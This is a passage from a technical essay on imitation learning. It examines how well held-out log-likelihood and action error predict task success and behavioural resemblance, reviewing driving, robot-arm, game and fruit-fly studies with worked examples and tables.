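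Some variation in the demonstrator's actions makes the divergence finite again. If both policies are Gaussians with spread σ and centres a distance d apart, the divergence per dimension is d²/(2σ²). Keeping the excess to 0.0001 nats requires d to be at most 1.4% of σ. If d is 10% of σ, the divergence is 0.005 nats per step, or 5 nats over 1,000 steps, so there is no guarantee. Halving σ quadruples the divergence for the same d, so the guarantee is weakest for the most precise demonstrators.

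Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small action errors can lead to large errors in an imitator's own runs, even when the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially both without control and under the demonstrator's control. For some such systems, every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error over T steps of its own runs at least in proportion to 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's situations, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. Adding noise doesn't help if the noise is the same in every situation.

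The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings the imitator learns from. Each system can move in two directions, but the recordings show movement in only one. Copying the demonstrator's control in that direction removes an interaction between the two directions that had helped keep the first system stable. The imitator must then choose how strongly to respond to movement in the other direction, with no information about it from the recordings.

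In one version of the example, the response must be between −2.4 and −0.4 times the displacement to stabilise the first system, and between −0.1 and 1.9 times to stabilise the second, so no single value stabilises both. The best compromise, −0.25, lets a displacement grow by 15% per step in either system. After 32 steps, an error that was too small to notice is about 88 times as large.

Simchowitz and colleagues trained a network on a system built this way. As training continued, its validation loss fell, but it performed worse in its own runs. Even random actions did better than the learned policies, because the system settles when nothing systematically pushes it. The validation loss was a squared error, so the network's log-likelihood under a Gaussian of fixed spread would have improved as its behaviour got worse.

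This is a deliberate worst case, and it doesn't show that errors grow exponentially on ordinary robots. The experiments also suggest ways around the problem. A diffusion policy did better than the plain network, and predicting several actions at once improved it further. An imitator with memory could infer which system it was controlling from how the system responded to its last action. Plain behavioural cloning also avoids exponential growth if the demonstrator's situations are spread widely enough in every direction. But if the system can be unstable without control, the researchers prove that there are tasks no method can learn safely from recordings alone.

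### Mistaking an effect for a cause

An imitator can also predict most recorded actions well without learning what made the demonstrator act. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It fits the recordings well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the car brakes. An imitator whose camera image hides the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake for the pedestrian ahead.

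Experiments with simulated control tasks and Atari video games tested this. Identical networks were trained on the same demonstrations, but some also received the demonstrator's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others in their own runs, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had the lower validation loss but won less reward.

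They also reproduce another team's results from a driving simulation based on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*:

| Input | Validation score (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current view and the car's past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Current view only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The imitator that received the car's past path predicted held-out actions better than the one that didn't, but it drove little more than half as far and had about twice as many interventions and collisions. The original table labels the validation score "perplexity", but perplexity can't be below 1, so the values are probably log losses.

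These results are consistent with the chain rule, which guarantees that a model's own runs resemble the driver's only if its excess loss over the driver's entropy is known to be very small. Nobody knows that entropy, and both imitators may be much too far from the driver to meet the condition. The same applies to Pong, where a nearly zero loss per decision can add up to several nats over a game.

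The dashboard light can also break the requirement that the environment respond as it did in the recordings. Suppose the camera takes each picture a moment after the driver presses the pedal. The light then shows the action the imitator has to predict, and an imitator that brakes exactly when the light is on can reach a log-likelihood of zero, the maximum. In the imitator's own run, the light comes on only after the imitator brakes, so it never brakes.

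Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs are causes, because the brake light and the braking occur together in every recording. de Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then found the best subset either by letting the network act and measuring its reward, or by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions.

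### Copying the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies a common form of this confusion, in which the misleading input is the demonstrator's previous action. In its example, a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action predicts every action correctly except the switch from brake to throttle, but in its own run it would never pull away.

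In the earlier car log, the baseline that repeats the last action with probability 0.99 scored better than the braking imitator. But if the baseline controlled the brake, it would switch it on or off about once every ten seconds, whatever was on the road, and would brake half the time, compared with 5% for the driver.

Wen and colleagues argue that an imitator copies past actions when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can recover earlier ones from its inputs. Two successive video frames show how fast other cars are moving, which a driver needs to know, but they also show whether the driver was braking. Wen and colleagues cite several earlier projects in which adding past frames raised the likelihood of held-out demonstrations but lowered the reward. Overfitting to the training recordings can't explain the lower reward, because the held-out likelihood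 improved.

To look for copying, they trained imitators on six simulated robots, giving each imitator two successive observations. They then trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions. On all six robots, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. The network's squared error on the imitator was about a third of its error on the demonstrator for a running robot called HalfCheetah, and about one-fortieth for a humanoid. Imitators whose actions were more predictable relative to their demonstrators' tended to earn a smaller share of the demonstrator's reward. One two-legged walker fell because it kept its right knee extended instead of bending it, and some HalfCheetah imitators never started to move.

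However, actions can be easier to predict even without copying. A network trained on squared error learns the average action, which removes the random variation in the demonstrator's behaviour. The cheetahs that never started moving are more direct evidence of copying, since a cheetah that is standing still and repeats its last action will keep standing still.

These experiments violate the condition that the imitator must see what the demonstrator acted on. The imitators received only part of the robot's state and used the previous action as a substitute for the rest. The actions were also continuous, so even with the full state, a small error per step would have guaranteed little about the imitators' own runs.

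The proposed remedy needs no new recordings or trial runs. During training, a second network learns to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal representation, and the imitator learns to prevent this. The second network also receives the correct next action, so training does not push the imitator to discard information that the two actions share. The remedy improved performance considerably across the tasks tested.

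### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that an imitator can fail in the same way even without seeing past frames. Their policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". They trained it by default on ten hours of driving by a program in the CARLA simulator, then tested it in the training town and a new town, in varying traffic.

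In the recordings, a car stopped at one moment is almost always still stopped at the next. The policy therefore learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. In its own runs, it stopped too often and had difficulty starting again, a failure called the inertia problem.

An imitator can ignore the traffic light and still score well on log-likelihood. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at each red light, its log has ten entries per second, and the driver pulls away as soon as the light turns green. While the car is stopped, an imitator that always assigns a probability of 299/300 to staying stopped has an average log loss of 0.022 nats, and its most probable action matches 99.7% of the entries. If it always takes that action, it never moves again. If it samples its actions instead, it pulls away after 30 seconds on average, whether the light is red or green.

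The assumption that the excess is small over a whole episode fails here. The driver's entropy is zero, so the excess is the full 0.022 nats per entry, or 6.7 nats for each stop, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything. The policy that Codevilla and colleagues tested also output a single action for each control instead of sampling from probabilities. Their demonstrator used information about the scene that the imitator's camera and speed sensor might not provide.

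More driving data of the same kind won't necessarily help, since ordinary driving adds many uneventful moments for each informative one. Codevilla and colleagues found that extra demonstrations brought diminishing returns and in some cases worsened performance in unfamiliar settings. To reduce the inertia problem, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This made it rely less on the speed reading and more on visual cues, such as free space ahead and the colour of traffic lights.

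*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats inertia and copying as forms of causal confusion, but notes that some researchers attribute such failures to the change in situations when the imitator takes over. It reports that, under either description, nobody has shown that a remedy for one form works on another. It also describes a case in which part of the correct output can be copied exactly from the input. Copying then solves the prediction problem exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

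An evaluator can still find some of these shortcuts in recordings by separately scoring the moments when the demonstrator's action changes. At the red light, the imitator's loss is 0.003 nats on each entry where the car stays stopped, but 5.7 nats on the one where the driver pulls away.

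## Likelihood and success at the task

A log-likelihood guarantees good behaviour only if the imitator's excess loss is too small for most imitators to achieve and most evaluators to measure. A higher score might still be a useful sign of better performance. Several groups have tested this by scoring imitators on recordings and then having them attempt the task. The groups' results depend heavily on whether they compare versions of one model or different kinds of model.

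### DeepMind's simulated house

DeepMind's 2020 project *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, on imitating people in a virtual room of toys, was an early large test of how likelihood relates to success at the task. In each recorded episode, one person typed an instruction or question and a second person carried it out or answered. DeepMind collected about 610,000 episodes and held out a tenth of them.

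The simplest agent learned by behavioural cloning alone. A second agent also learned, as side tasks, to judge whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode and to recognise which objects were in view. Two more agents did all this and also trained interactively, acting in the room while a separate network rewarded them according to how closely their behaviour resembled the recorded people's. For one of these two, DeepMind also replayed instructions from the human recordings during part of the training.

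People then watched about 10,000 episodes of each agent and judged whether it had done what the instruction or question required.

| Training | Episodes judged successful |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20.1% |
| Cloning and side tasks | 37.3% |
| Cloning, side tasks and interaction | 46.8% |
| The same, with replayed human instructions | 57.0% |

The raters judged the recorded people successful more than 90% of the time. Yet both interactively trained agents assigned lower probability to held-out human movements than the two agents trained without interaction.

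This comparison put log-likelihood at a disadvantage. Cloning maximises the score directly, while interactive training also optimises a reward, so some loss of likelihood was to be expected. DeepMind also chose when to stop training each agent by its performance on scripted tasks rather than its log-probability. The result still shows that an agent can become much better at the task while losing some likelihood. The reward covered situations that the agent's own actions had produced, and a score computed on recorded histories does not include those situations.

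DeepMind then studied the measures themselves in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), using live evaluation as the standard. People gave instructions to each agent over about 2,200 five-minute episodes, and the study compared the results with three cheaper measures. One was the log-probability of held-out human actions, and another was a set of scripted tasks that a program could score, such as lifting a named object.

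The third was a new method, the Standardised Test Suite, which replays a recorded human episode up to a chosen moment, such as just after an instruction. The agent then takes over, and people watch a video of what it does and mark success or failure. The suite had ten scenarios in each of 16 categories, and every agent attempted each scenario ten times.

A rank correlation shows how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The rank correlation with live evaluation was 0.46 for log-probability, 0.64 for the scripted tasks and 0.81 for the test suite.

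The p-value reported for log-probability, 0.045, implies a sample of about 20 agents, so the 95% interval around its correlation of 0.46 runs from roughly zero to 0.75. People also tended to give easier instructions to weaker agents in live evaluation, which could lower all three correlations. Log-probability probably carried some information about success, but how much is unclear.

Most of that information concerned bad agents. Many of the better agents had log-probabilities close to the highest any agent reached, so the measure barely distinguished between them.

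### Why a decisive action counts so little

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* attributes the weak correlation to averaging over all steps, which gives each of the many idle steps the same weight as the one step in which someone grasps an object. The study also gives the example of a T-shaped maze, where only the choice at the junction matters.

Suppose a recorded walk through the maze takes 100 steps. Imitator A always turns the correct way at the junction. On each of the other 99 steps, it gives the recorded action a probability of 0.95, and its only other action is a harmless pause. Imitator B raises that probability to 0.97 on those 99 steps but chooses its turn at random.

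| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 99 ordinary steps | 5.08 | 3.02 |
| Loss at the junction | 0 | 0.69 |
| Average log-likelihood per step | −0.051 | −0.037 |
| Reaches the goal | always | half the time |

B has the higher score because its small gains on 99 unimportant steps outweigh its complete failure to learn the one step that matters. The theory doesn't rule this out, because neither imitator is close enough to the demonstrator for the guarantees to apply.

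### Four policies on one robot arm

The DeepMind studies used true log-probabilities, but most losses used to train robot policies, including diffusion and flow-matching losses, are not log-likelihoods. Many researchers also report action error, the distance between the policy's output and the recorded action. When action error fails to predict success at the task, likelihood probably does too, because action error ranks policies as a log-likelihood with a fixed spread would. A diffusion loss may fail to predict success even where likelihood would predict it.

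Cowling's ball-picking study, published in October 2026, is one of the more detailed tests on a real robot arm. It covered four types of policy, which were ACT, diffusion policy, and two that start from pretrained weights, SmolVLA and π0.5. Cowling scored 82 trained models on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 attempts on the robot.

Within each kind of policy, models with lower action error tended to succeed more often. The rank correlation between error and success, ideally −1, ranged from −0.23 for one version of the diffusion policy to −0.88 for ACT. But more demonstrations improve both error and success, so the two would be correlated even if error gave no information about success beyond what the number of demonstrations gives. Cowling simulated that case by giving every model the average success rate for its number of demonstrations. The simulated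 correlation for ACT was −0.89, and those for the other policies were similarly close to the real ones.

The correlation disappeared among models trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds. However, most models made only ten attempts, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, which could easily hide a modest relationship.

Across different kinds of policy, those with lower errors tended to succeed less often. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. The diffusion policy trained on unedited recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

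That correlation rests on only five entries, and Cowling counted the diffusion policy twice, once for each version of its training data. A random ordering of five would reach +0.90 or higher about 4% of the time. Cowling also measured error over the next 100 steps of ACT's output but only the next 24 of the diffusion policy's. Predictions get worse further ahead, so part of the inversion comes from how the errors were measured.

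SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both errors cover 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%.

### Arms that never start

Nearly all of that difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA's arm never left its resting position. When Cowling counted only attempts in which the arm moved, the success rates were 71% and 73%. Among these attempts, action error also predicted success well across all the SmolVLA models, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

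SmolVLA failed to start in 47% of its attempts, and the diffusion policy trained on unedited recordings failed to start in 96%. ACT and π0.5 never failed this way. Testing on held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moved in the end. A policy that stays still may even score well on them, because each unedited recording begins with a pause during which the correct prediction is to stay still. The failure resembles the inertia problem in self-driving, where a car stops and doesn't pull away.

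Cowling tested the explanation by cutting the pauses out of the diffusion policy's training data. The policy then succeeded in 34 of 70 attempts, up from 2 of 40, while its error on held-out recordings rose slightly. Cowling had also cut the pauses from the held-out recordings, so the two errors aren't directly comparable, but neither indicated such a large improvement.

Another cause was that the room was dimmer during the tests than during the recordings. In a separate test with brighter light, the diffusion policy trained on unedited recordings started in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same models in dim light. Recordings made under the original lights can't show how a policy will respond to a darker room.

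Four SmolVLA models were trained on the same 200 demonstrations, with only the random seed changed. Their action errors differed by only about 1%, but they started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts.

Cowling proposes testing for this failure offline by showing the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and checking whether its output would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this test predicts which arms will start moving.

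### Picking a checkpoint

Even with the model and dataset fixed, a developer still has to choose a checkpoint, usually by validation loss. For diffusion and flow-matching policies, the checkpoint with the lowest loss can be at the opposite end of the training run from the one that performs best at the task.

Cowling scored 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs. For the diffusion policy and SmolVLA, the average held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint for every amount of data, and by the end of training it had risen to 2.0 to 5.3 times its starting value. Meanwhile, the error in the policies' actions stayed roughly level with small datasets and fell by up to 29% with large ones. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run after a tenth of its training, before the action error fell.

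According to Cowling, long training teaches the network to pull any noisy input towards actions it has memorised. On a new recording, the correct action isn't among them, so the network's corrections are confidently wrong at many noise levels and the average loss rises. But the robot carries out the action reached at the end of the whole sequence of corrections, which is a memorised action that suits the situation increasingly well. For ACT, whose loss is an action error, the two measures agreed.

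Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the robot, so the study doesn't show whether success followed the loss or the action error during training. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* reports how success changed during training for a simulated arm that moves a chess king between two named squares. Its policy was π0.5, a flow-matching model, and each version made 1,000 attempts. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when the policy never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10%.

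Action error fell steadily in this study, but it didn't separate good models from bad ones. After about 79,000 updates, models trained on 100 to 10,000 demonstrations all had errors of 22 to 24 mm, while their success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

That comparison used action errors and success rates from different stages of training. The researchers measured action error while the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was constant. They measured success after a short "cool-down", in which they reduced the learning rate to zero. With 10,000 demonstrations, one checkpoint succeeded in 29% of attempts before the cool-down and 60% after. Action errors measured after the cool-down might have distinguished the models better.

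Concern about choosing checkpoints by validation loss predates both studies. In the robomimic study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested 30 or 40 checkpoints from each training run in simulation, making 50 attempts with each. They then compared the best checkpoint with the one that had the lowest validation loss. According to Cowling's summary, the checkpoint with the lowest loss could perform 50% to 100% worse than the best one.

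Luck inflates that gap a little. If 40 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50%, the best of them would score about 65% over 50 attempts by chance, and a checkpoint chosen by any other rule would look about a quarter worse. The reported differences are much larger than that.

The robomimic result may bear on likelihood more directly than those of the other robot studies. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) mention in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that Mandlekar and colleagues used policies that output a mixture of Gaussians. Developers normally train such policies on log-likelihood. If the validation loss was that log-likelihood, then selecting checkpoints by a true likelihood also led to poor choices.

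### Scoring only the critical moments

If unimportant steps dominate the average, an evaluator can leave them out. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for squared action error. A vision-language model marks the stretches of each held-out recording in which precision matters, such as grasping an object or lining it up with a target, and the evaluator measures error only within them.

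The evaluator also averages overlapping predictions if the robot does so when it acts. It allows the policy to be very slightly early or late, since a grasp that happens a moment later than the recorded one may work just as well.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 27 policies in a simulator with 49 tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between error and success, so −1 is ideal. The groups overlap, so their sizes add up to more than 27.

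| What differed between the policies | Policies | Error over whole recordings | Critical-interval error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the part that outputs actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Pretrained vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
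| All policies | 27 | −0.61 | −0.87 |

Ordinary error ranked the policies perfectly when they differed only in length of training, and almost backwards when they differed in amount of data. The second result is the opposite of Cowling's, where more data reduced every policy's error. But Cowling's largest dataset had only 200 demonstrations, while Huang and colleagues used varying shares of a set of about 10,000.

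The groups are too small for their individual correlations to mean much, because three policies fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. The correlation across all 27 policies is stronger evidence, and so is the effect on which policy would be chosen. The policy with the lowest ordinary error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the best policy, whereas the policy with the lowest critical-interval error was the best. Restricting the error to critical intervals, without the other adjustments, strengthened the overall correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, the largest gain from any single step.

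Results on a real arm were mixed. When the task was pouring water in unfamiliar surroundings, the new measure ranked four policies perfectly. For two other tasks, different operators had recorded the training and validation demonstrations, and the correlations were weaker. When the task was unplugging something in unfamiliar surroundings, both measures had a correlation of +0.40, the wrong direction. A policy can apparently get a high error just for moving in a different style from the validation operator.

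The method probably wouldn't have detected Cowling's motionless arms either, because leaving the resting position is neither a grasp nor a precise alignment. Huang and colleagues also say that the method is less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to log-likelihood by reporting a separate average for critical intervals. These intervals should cover whole stages of the task, not just the steps where the demonstrator did something notable. If the evaluator scored only the steps where the demonstrator closed the gripper, an imitator that tried to close it at every step would get a perfect score. An interval that runs from the approach to the lift also includes the steps where the gripper should stay open.

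### Games in which lower loss went with higher scores

The best evidence in favour of log-likelihood comes from video games. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) cloned expert programs in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. They trained networks of many sizes with different amounts of computation and measured their log loss on held-out games. Each Atari network then played 100 games and each NetHack network at least 500, so chance had much less effect than in the robot studies.

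For each amount of computation, the researchers picked the network with the lowest log loss and compared its loss with its average game score. In every game, the score rose smoothly as the loss fell. In seven of the eight Atari games, imitators reached the expert's score. In NetHack, the best imitator scored 7,784 with one type of character, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier method that learned only from recordings. The program it imitated averaged about 17,300.

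More computation improves both loss and score, as more demonstrations did in Cowling's study, so the smooth curve doesn't prove that loss is informative once the amount of computation is known. But Tuyls and colleagues also varied the size of the network while holding computation fixed. Loss was lowest and score was highest at a medium size, and the plot of scores looked like a mirror image of the plot of losses. This is better evidence that the log loss is informative in its own right.

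For a NetHack dataset of 40 billion steps, however, the fitted curves put the lowest loss at 138 million parameters and the highest score at 32 million. A developer who chose the size by loss would have trained a network more than four times as large as the one predicted to score highest. The gap may partly come from the curve fitting, because the uncertainty ranges for the two growth rates overlap and a second fitting method made the rates nearly equal.

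Several features of these games favoured likelihood as a predictor of success. The demonstrator in each game was a single program, so the imitators didn't have to reconcile people with different habits. The recordings contained about a billion steps for each Atari game and up to 55 billion for NetHack. The games also award points throughout, which is partly why Tuyls and colleagues chose them. A small improvement in prediction can earn a few more points, whereas a robot that grasps the chess king better but drops it just before the target square gets no credit for the improvement.

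If an imitator must complete all ten stages of a task, raising its success rate at each stage from 80% to 90% raises its overall success rate from 11% to 35%. At 50% per stage, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, and even a large improvement would be hard to see. In the simulated chess task, no model succeeded before about 4,000 updates. The arm first learned to touch the piece, then to grip and lift it, and only later to place it.

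Results from driving are similar to those from games. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that models with lower log loss also drove better in a realistic simulator. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested imitation models on unfamiliar simulated driving scenes and measured collisions, departures from the road and progress towards the goal. Performance improved with more training data and began to level off after about 20,000 scenes. Because that study plotted performance against the amount of data rather than the loss, it is stronger evidence for using larger datasets than for using log-likelihood as a measure.

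### Restarting training and keeping the likeliest model

Beliaev and colleagues tested likelihood as a way to choose between repeated training runs. Their tasks were small grid worlds, in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava or moving obstacles, or has to unlock a door. They trained on 1,000 recorded decisions from ten simulated demonstrators of varying skill. They then restarted training from new random settings up to 20 times and kept the model with the highest likelihood. Over 100 repetitions, the chosen model outperformed the average demonstrator this often:

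| Task | One run | Likeliest of 5 | Likeliest of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Lava | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Obstacles | 37% | 77% | 84% |
| Locked door | 25% | 48% | 59% |

Choosing the model with the highest log-likelihood was usually better than relying on a single run, but it was less reliable for finding an excellent model. The model chosen this way from 20 beat the best demonstrator in 29% of repetitions of the obstacle task and in none of the locked-door task.

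Beliaev and colleagues fitted a policy together with a skill level for each demonstrator, and treated a demonstrator's choices as a mixture of that policy and random actions. Their likelihood therefore differs slightly from an ordinary policy log-likelihood. It rewards a model for assigning a low skill level to an unskilled demonstrator, whereas the ordinary measure rewards a policy for acting as unskilfully as the demonstrator did.

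These results look inconsistent with Cowling's, where held-out error did not help in choosing between seeds. The likely reason is that some of Beliaev and colleagues' runs got stuck during training and fitted the data badly, which showed in their likelihoods. Cowling's SmolVLA runs all fitted the held-out demonstrations almost equally well, so their errors differed too little to help choose between them.

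### Where the score helps in practice

The safest use of a held-out score is to find broken runs. A run that used the wrong list of episodes or a faulty training setting often stands out from similar runs, and Cowling recommends action error for this purpose. DeepMind's researchers describe log-probability as an early warning that an agent will be particularly bad. A good score doesn't show that an agent will do well.

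The score can also help a developer decide when to stop training, if the loss measures the policy's actual output. ACT's error on held-out recordings stopped improving after 20% to 40% of its planned training. For diffusion and flow-matching policies, Cowling advises following the action error instead of the loss. Success may keep improving after either measure levels off. Cowling cites an earlier experiment in which ACT's simulated success rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by only 2%.

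Comparing versions of one model is riskier. The comparison is most trustworthy when the versions share the same data, demonstrators, action format and way of acting, and when the difference in score is large. The demonstrators matter because a policy could predict skilled and less skilled operators equally well, yet perform the task worse after training on the less skilled ones. In one of the robomimic tasks, fitting a square nut onto a rod, a policy succeeded in 66% of attempts after training on the two best operators' demonstrations and in 39% after training on the two worst operators'.

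The evidence least supports using log-likelihood to choose between different kinds of model. Cowling warns against using the score even to shortlist models for testing on the robot, because the model with the lowest error in that study performed worst at the task.

The offline score remains tempting because testing on the robot takes so many attempts. Reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 350 attempts with each policy. The Standardised Test Suite is a compromise for cases where a simulator can restore the exact situation from a recording, and DeepMind found that it took less than a sixth of the human hours needed for live evaluation. For tests on a real robot, Cowling recommends reporting how often the policy started and, separately, how often it then succeeded. For SmolVLA, the held-out error closely tracked how often the policy succeeded after starting, but was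 almost no guide to how often it started.

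## Likelihood and resemblance of behaviour

An imitator can succeed at a task without behaving like its demonstrator. "Resemblance" can mean four things. The imitator may assign the right probabilities to the demonstrator's next action. It may produce the same statistics over an episode, such as how often it stops or how soon it reverses a choice. It may reproduce the style that distinguishes one individual from others. Or it may reach its choices by the same process, such as by learning from its mistakes as a person does.

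Log-likelihood directly measures resemblance in the next action. If an imitator had a perfect score given the full history and the demonstrator's identity, then by the chain rule it would produce whole trajectories with the demonstrator's probabilities, so its episode statistics and style would also match. It could still choose its actions by a different process. Real imitators are imperfect, so researchers must test experimentally how far a better score means closer resemblance of the other kinds.

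### Two demonstrators at a fork

Suppose one demonstrator always turns left and another always turns right, each recorded half of the episodes, and every episode passes ten forks. A model without memory receives only the current fork as input, so its best prediction is 50% for each side, a loss of 0.693 nats per fork. When the model acts on its own, it turns left or right at random at each fork, so it behaves like neither demonstrator.

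A model with memory also has a loss of 0.693 nats at the first fork. That first turn identifies the demonstrator, so the model predicts every later turn with certainty. When it runs on its own, it makes the first turn at random and repeats it at every later fork, so each run looks like one of the two demonstrators. If an evaluator starts the run with a recorded left turn, the model keeps turning left.

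| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss over ten forks | 6.93 | 0.69 |
| Average share of left turns | 50% | 50% |
| Runs with ten identical turns | 0.2% | 100% |

Comparing only the average share of left turns would show no difference between the models, because both match the recordings. The models differ in how much this share varies from run to run, so a test of episode statistics should compare the spread as well as the average.

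Real individuals differ less than these two. Suppose one demonstrator goes left 60% of the time and the other 40%. Over 100 forks, they make about 60 and 40 left turns, which is an obvious difference in style. A model given the demonstrator's identity has an expected log loss of 0.673 nats per decision, only 0.02 lower than the 0.693 of a model that makes the same predictions for both.

Giving an ideal model with memory the demonstrator's identity also improves its log-likelihood only a little. The model can keep a separate policy for each of K equally common demonstrators and average the probabilities that these policies give to the whole sequence so far. This average is at least 1/K of the probability under the correct demonstrator's policy, so leaving out the identity lowers the total log-likelihood by at most ln K nats. With 1,000 demonstrators, that limit is 6.9 nats, however long the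 recording.

Networks can learn to distinguish demonstrators by learning to predict their movements. In *Learning Recurrent Representations for Hierarchical Behavior Modeling*, Eyjolfsdottir, Branson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to predict the next movement of a pen or a fruit fly. The network's higher layers came to represent the writer's identity and the fly's sex, although it was trained without labels for either.

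### Simulated fruit flies

Im and colleagues tested likelihood against other measures of resemblance on videos of ten male and ten female fruit flies sharing an arena. They compared a linear model with three neural networks: a convolutional network that received the last 50 frames, a recurrent network (which carries an internal state from frame to frame), and the hierarchical recurrent network that Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues had designed.

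At 30 frames a second, a fly barely moves between frames and usually goes on doing what it was doing. Two trivial rules, "stand still" and "keep the same velocity", therefore predict its next position quite well. Neither rule gives probabilities, so Im and colleagues scored them by position error. They then let each model move one fly for 30 frames among real flies. These are the errors for males whose courtship neurons had been switched on:

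| Model | Error one frame ahead | Error 30 frames ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 7.7 | 97.6 |
| Constant velocity | 5.0 | 97.7 |
| Linear | 2.9 | 54.6 |
| Convolutional | 3.0 | 26.9 |
| Recurrent | 2.8 | 20.7 |
| Hierarchical recurrent | 2.9 | 21.5 |

The linear model looks as good as the networks one frame ahead, but after a second its error is at least twice theirs. But a large error after a second doesn't prove a model is unrealistic, since a real fly could have taken several paths. Im and colleagues therefore also proposed sampling several simulated paths and scoring only the one closest to the real path.

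The model with the better likelihood sometimes had the worse multi-step error. The study covered both sexes of three genetic types of fly, and in all six groups the convolutional network had a worse likelihood than the hierarchical one. Its error after 30 frames was also worse for males, but for females it was less than half that of the hierarchical network in all three types. This may be partly because the likelihood also covers the wings and the body's apparent length, while the error covers only position.

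Im and colleagues then trained another network to tell two-second tracks of real flies from simulated ones, and asked expert biologists to do the same from videos. An accuracy of 50% would mean the simulated fly was indistinguishable from a real one. The table gives the results for the courting males. The last two rows give the distance between the simulated and real flies' distributions of speed and turning, so lower is better.

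| Measure | Convolutional | Recurrent | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy, one simulated fly | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Biologists' accuracy, one simulated fly | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| Biologists' accuracy, all flies simulated | 86% | 78% | 81% |
| Time spent chasing (real flies: 23%) | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Difference in speed | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Difference in turning | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

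The convolutional network's simulated fly was the hardest to detect among 19 real ones, despite the model's worse likelihood. The biologists saw only 20 simulated clips per model in this test, so chance could account for the differences. When all 20 flies were simulated, the convolutional network's flies were the easiest to detect of the three models'. Simulated flies react to one another, so one fly's odd movement can cause others to move oddly.

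No single statistic shows which model is most realistic. The linear model's courting males spent 16.5% of their time chasing, closer to the real 23% than any network's, yet biologists recognised its fully simulated groups as simulated 95% of the time. Its unmodified males chased 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.04% for real ones.

The histograms showed that all three networks produced flies that stopped too rarely. Im and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the networks too much for predicting the exact speed of a fast fly and too little for distinguishing a still fly from a slow one. They used the histograms, rather than the likelihood, to decide how long to train each network.

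Another way to improve simulations is to give the fly an internal state that changes at random. Teng, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning of Factored Multi-agent Reactive Models*, compared models of this kind with an ordinary recurrent network. Over 200 steps, the ordinary network's flies mostly moved in regular circles with steps of constant size. Models whose random state included discrete values produced flies that explored slowly and sometimes darted about. With only continuous values, the flies moved erratically. These differences were judged by eye from four examples, but they show faults that a researcher could miss in an average over single steps.

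### The style of a chess champion

Chess models that predict players of a given rating reproduce the behaviour of a population. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) tried to imitate 16 individual champions instead. They froze Maia-2 and trained only an embedding, a short list of numbers, to represent each player. In another version, they also searched 100 simulated lines of play.

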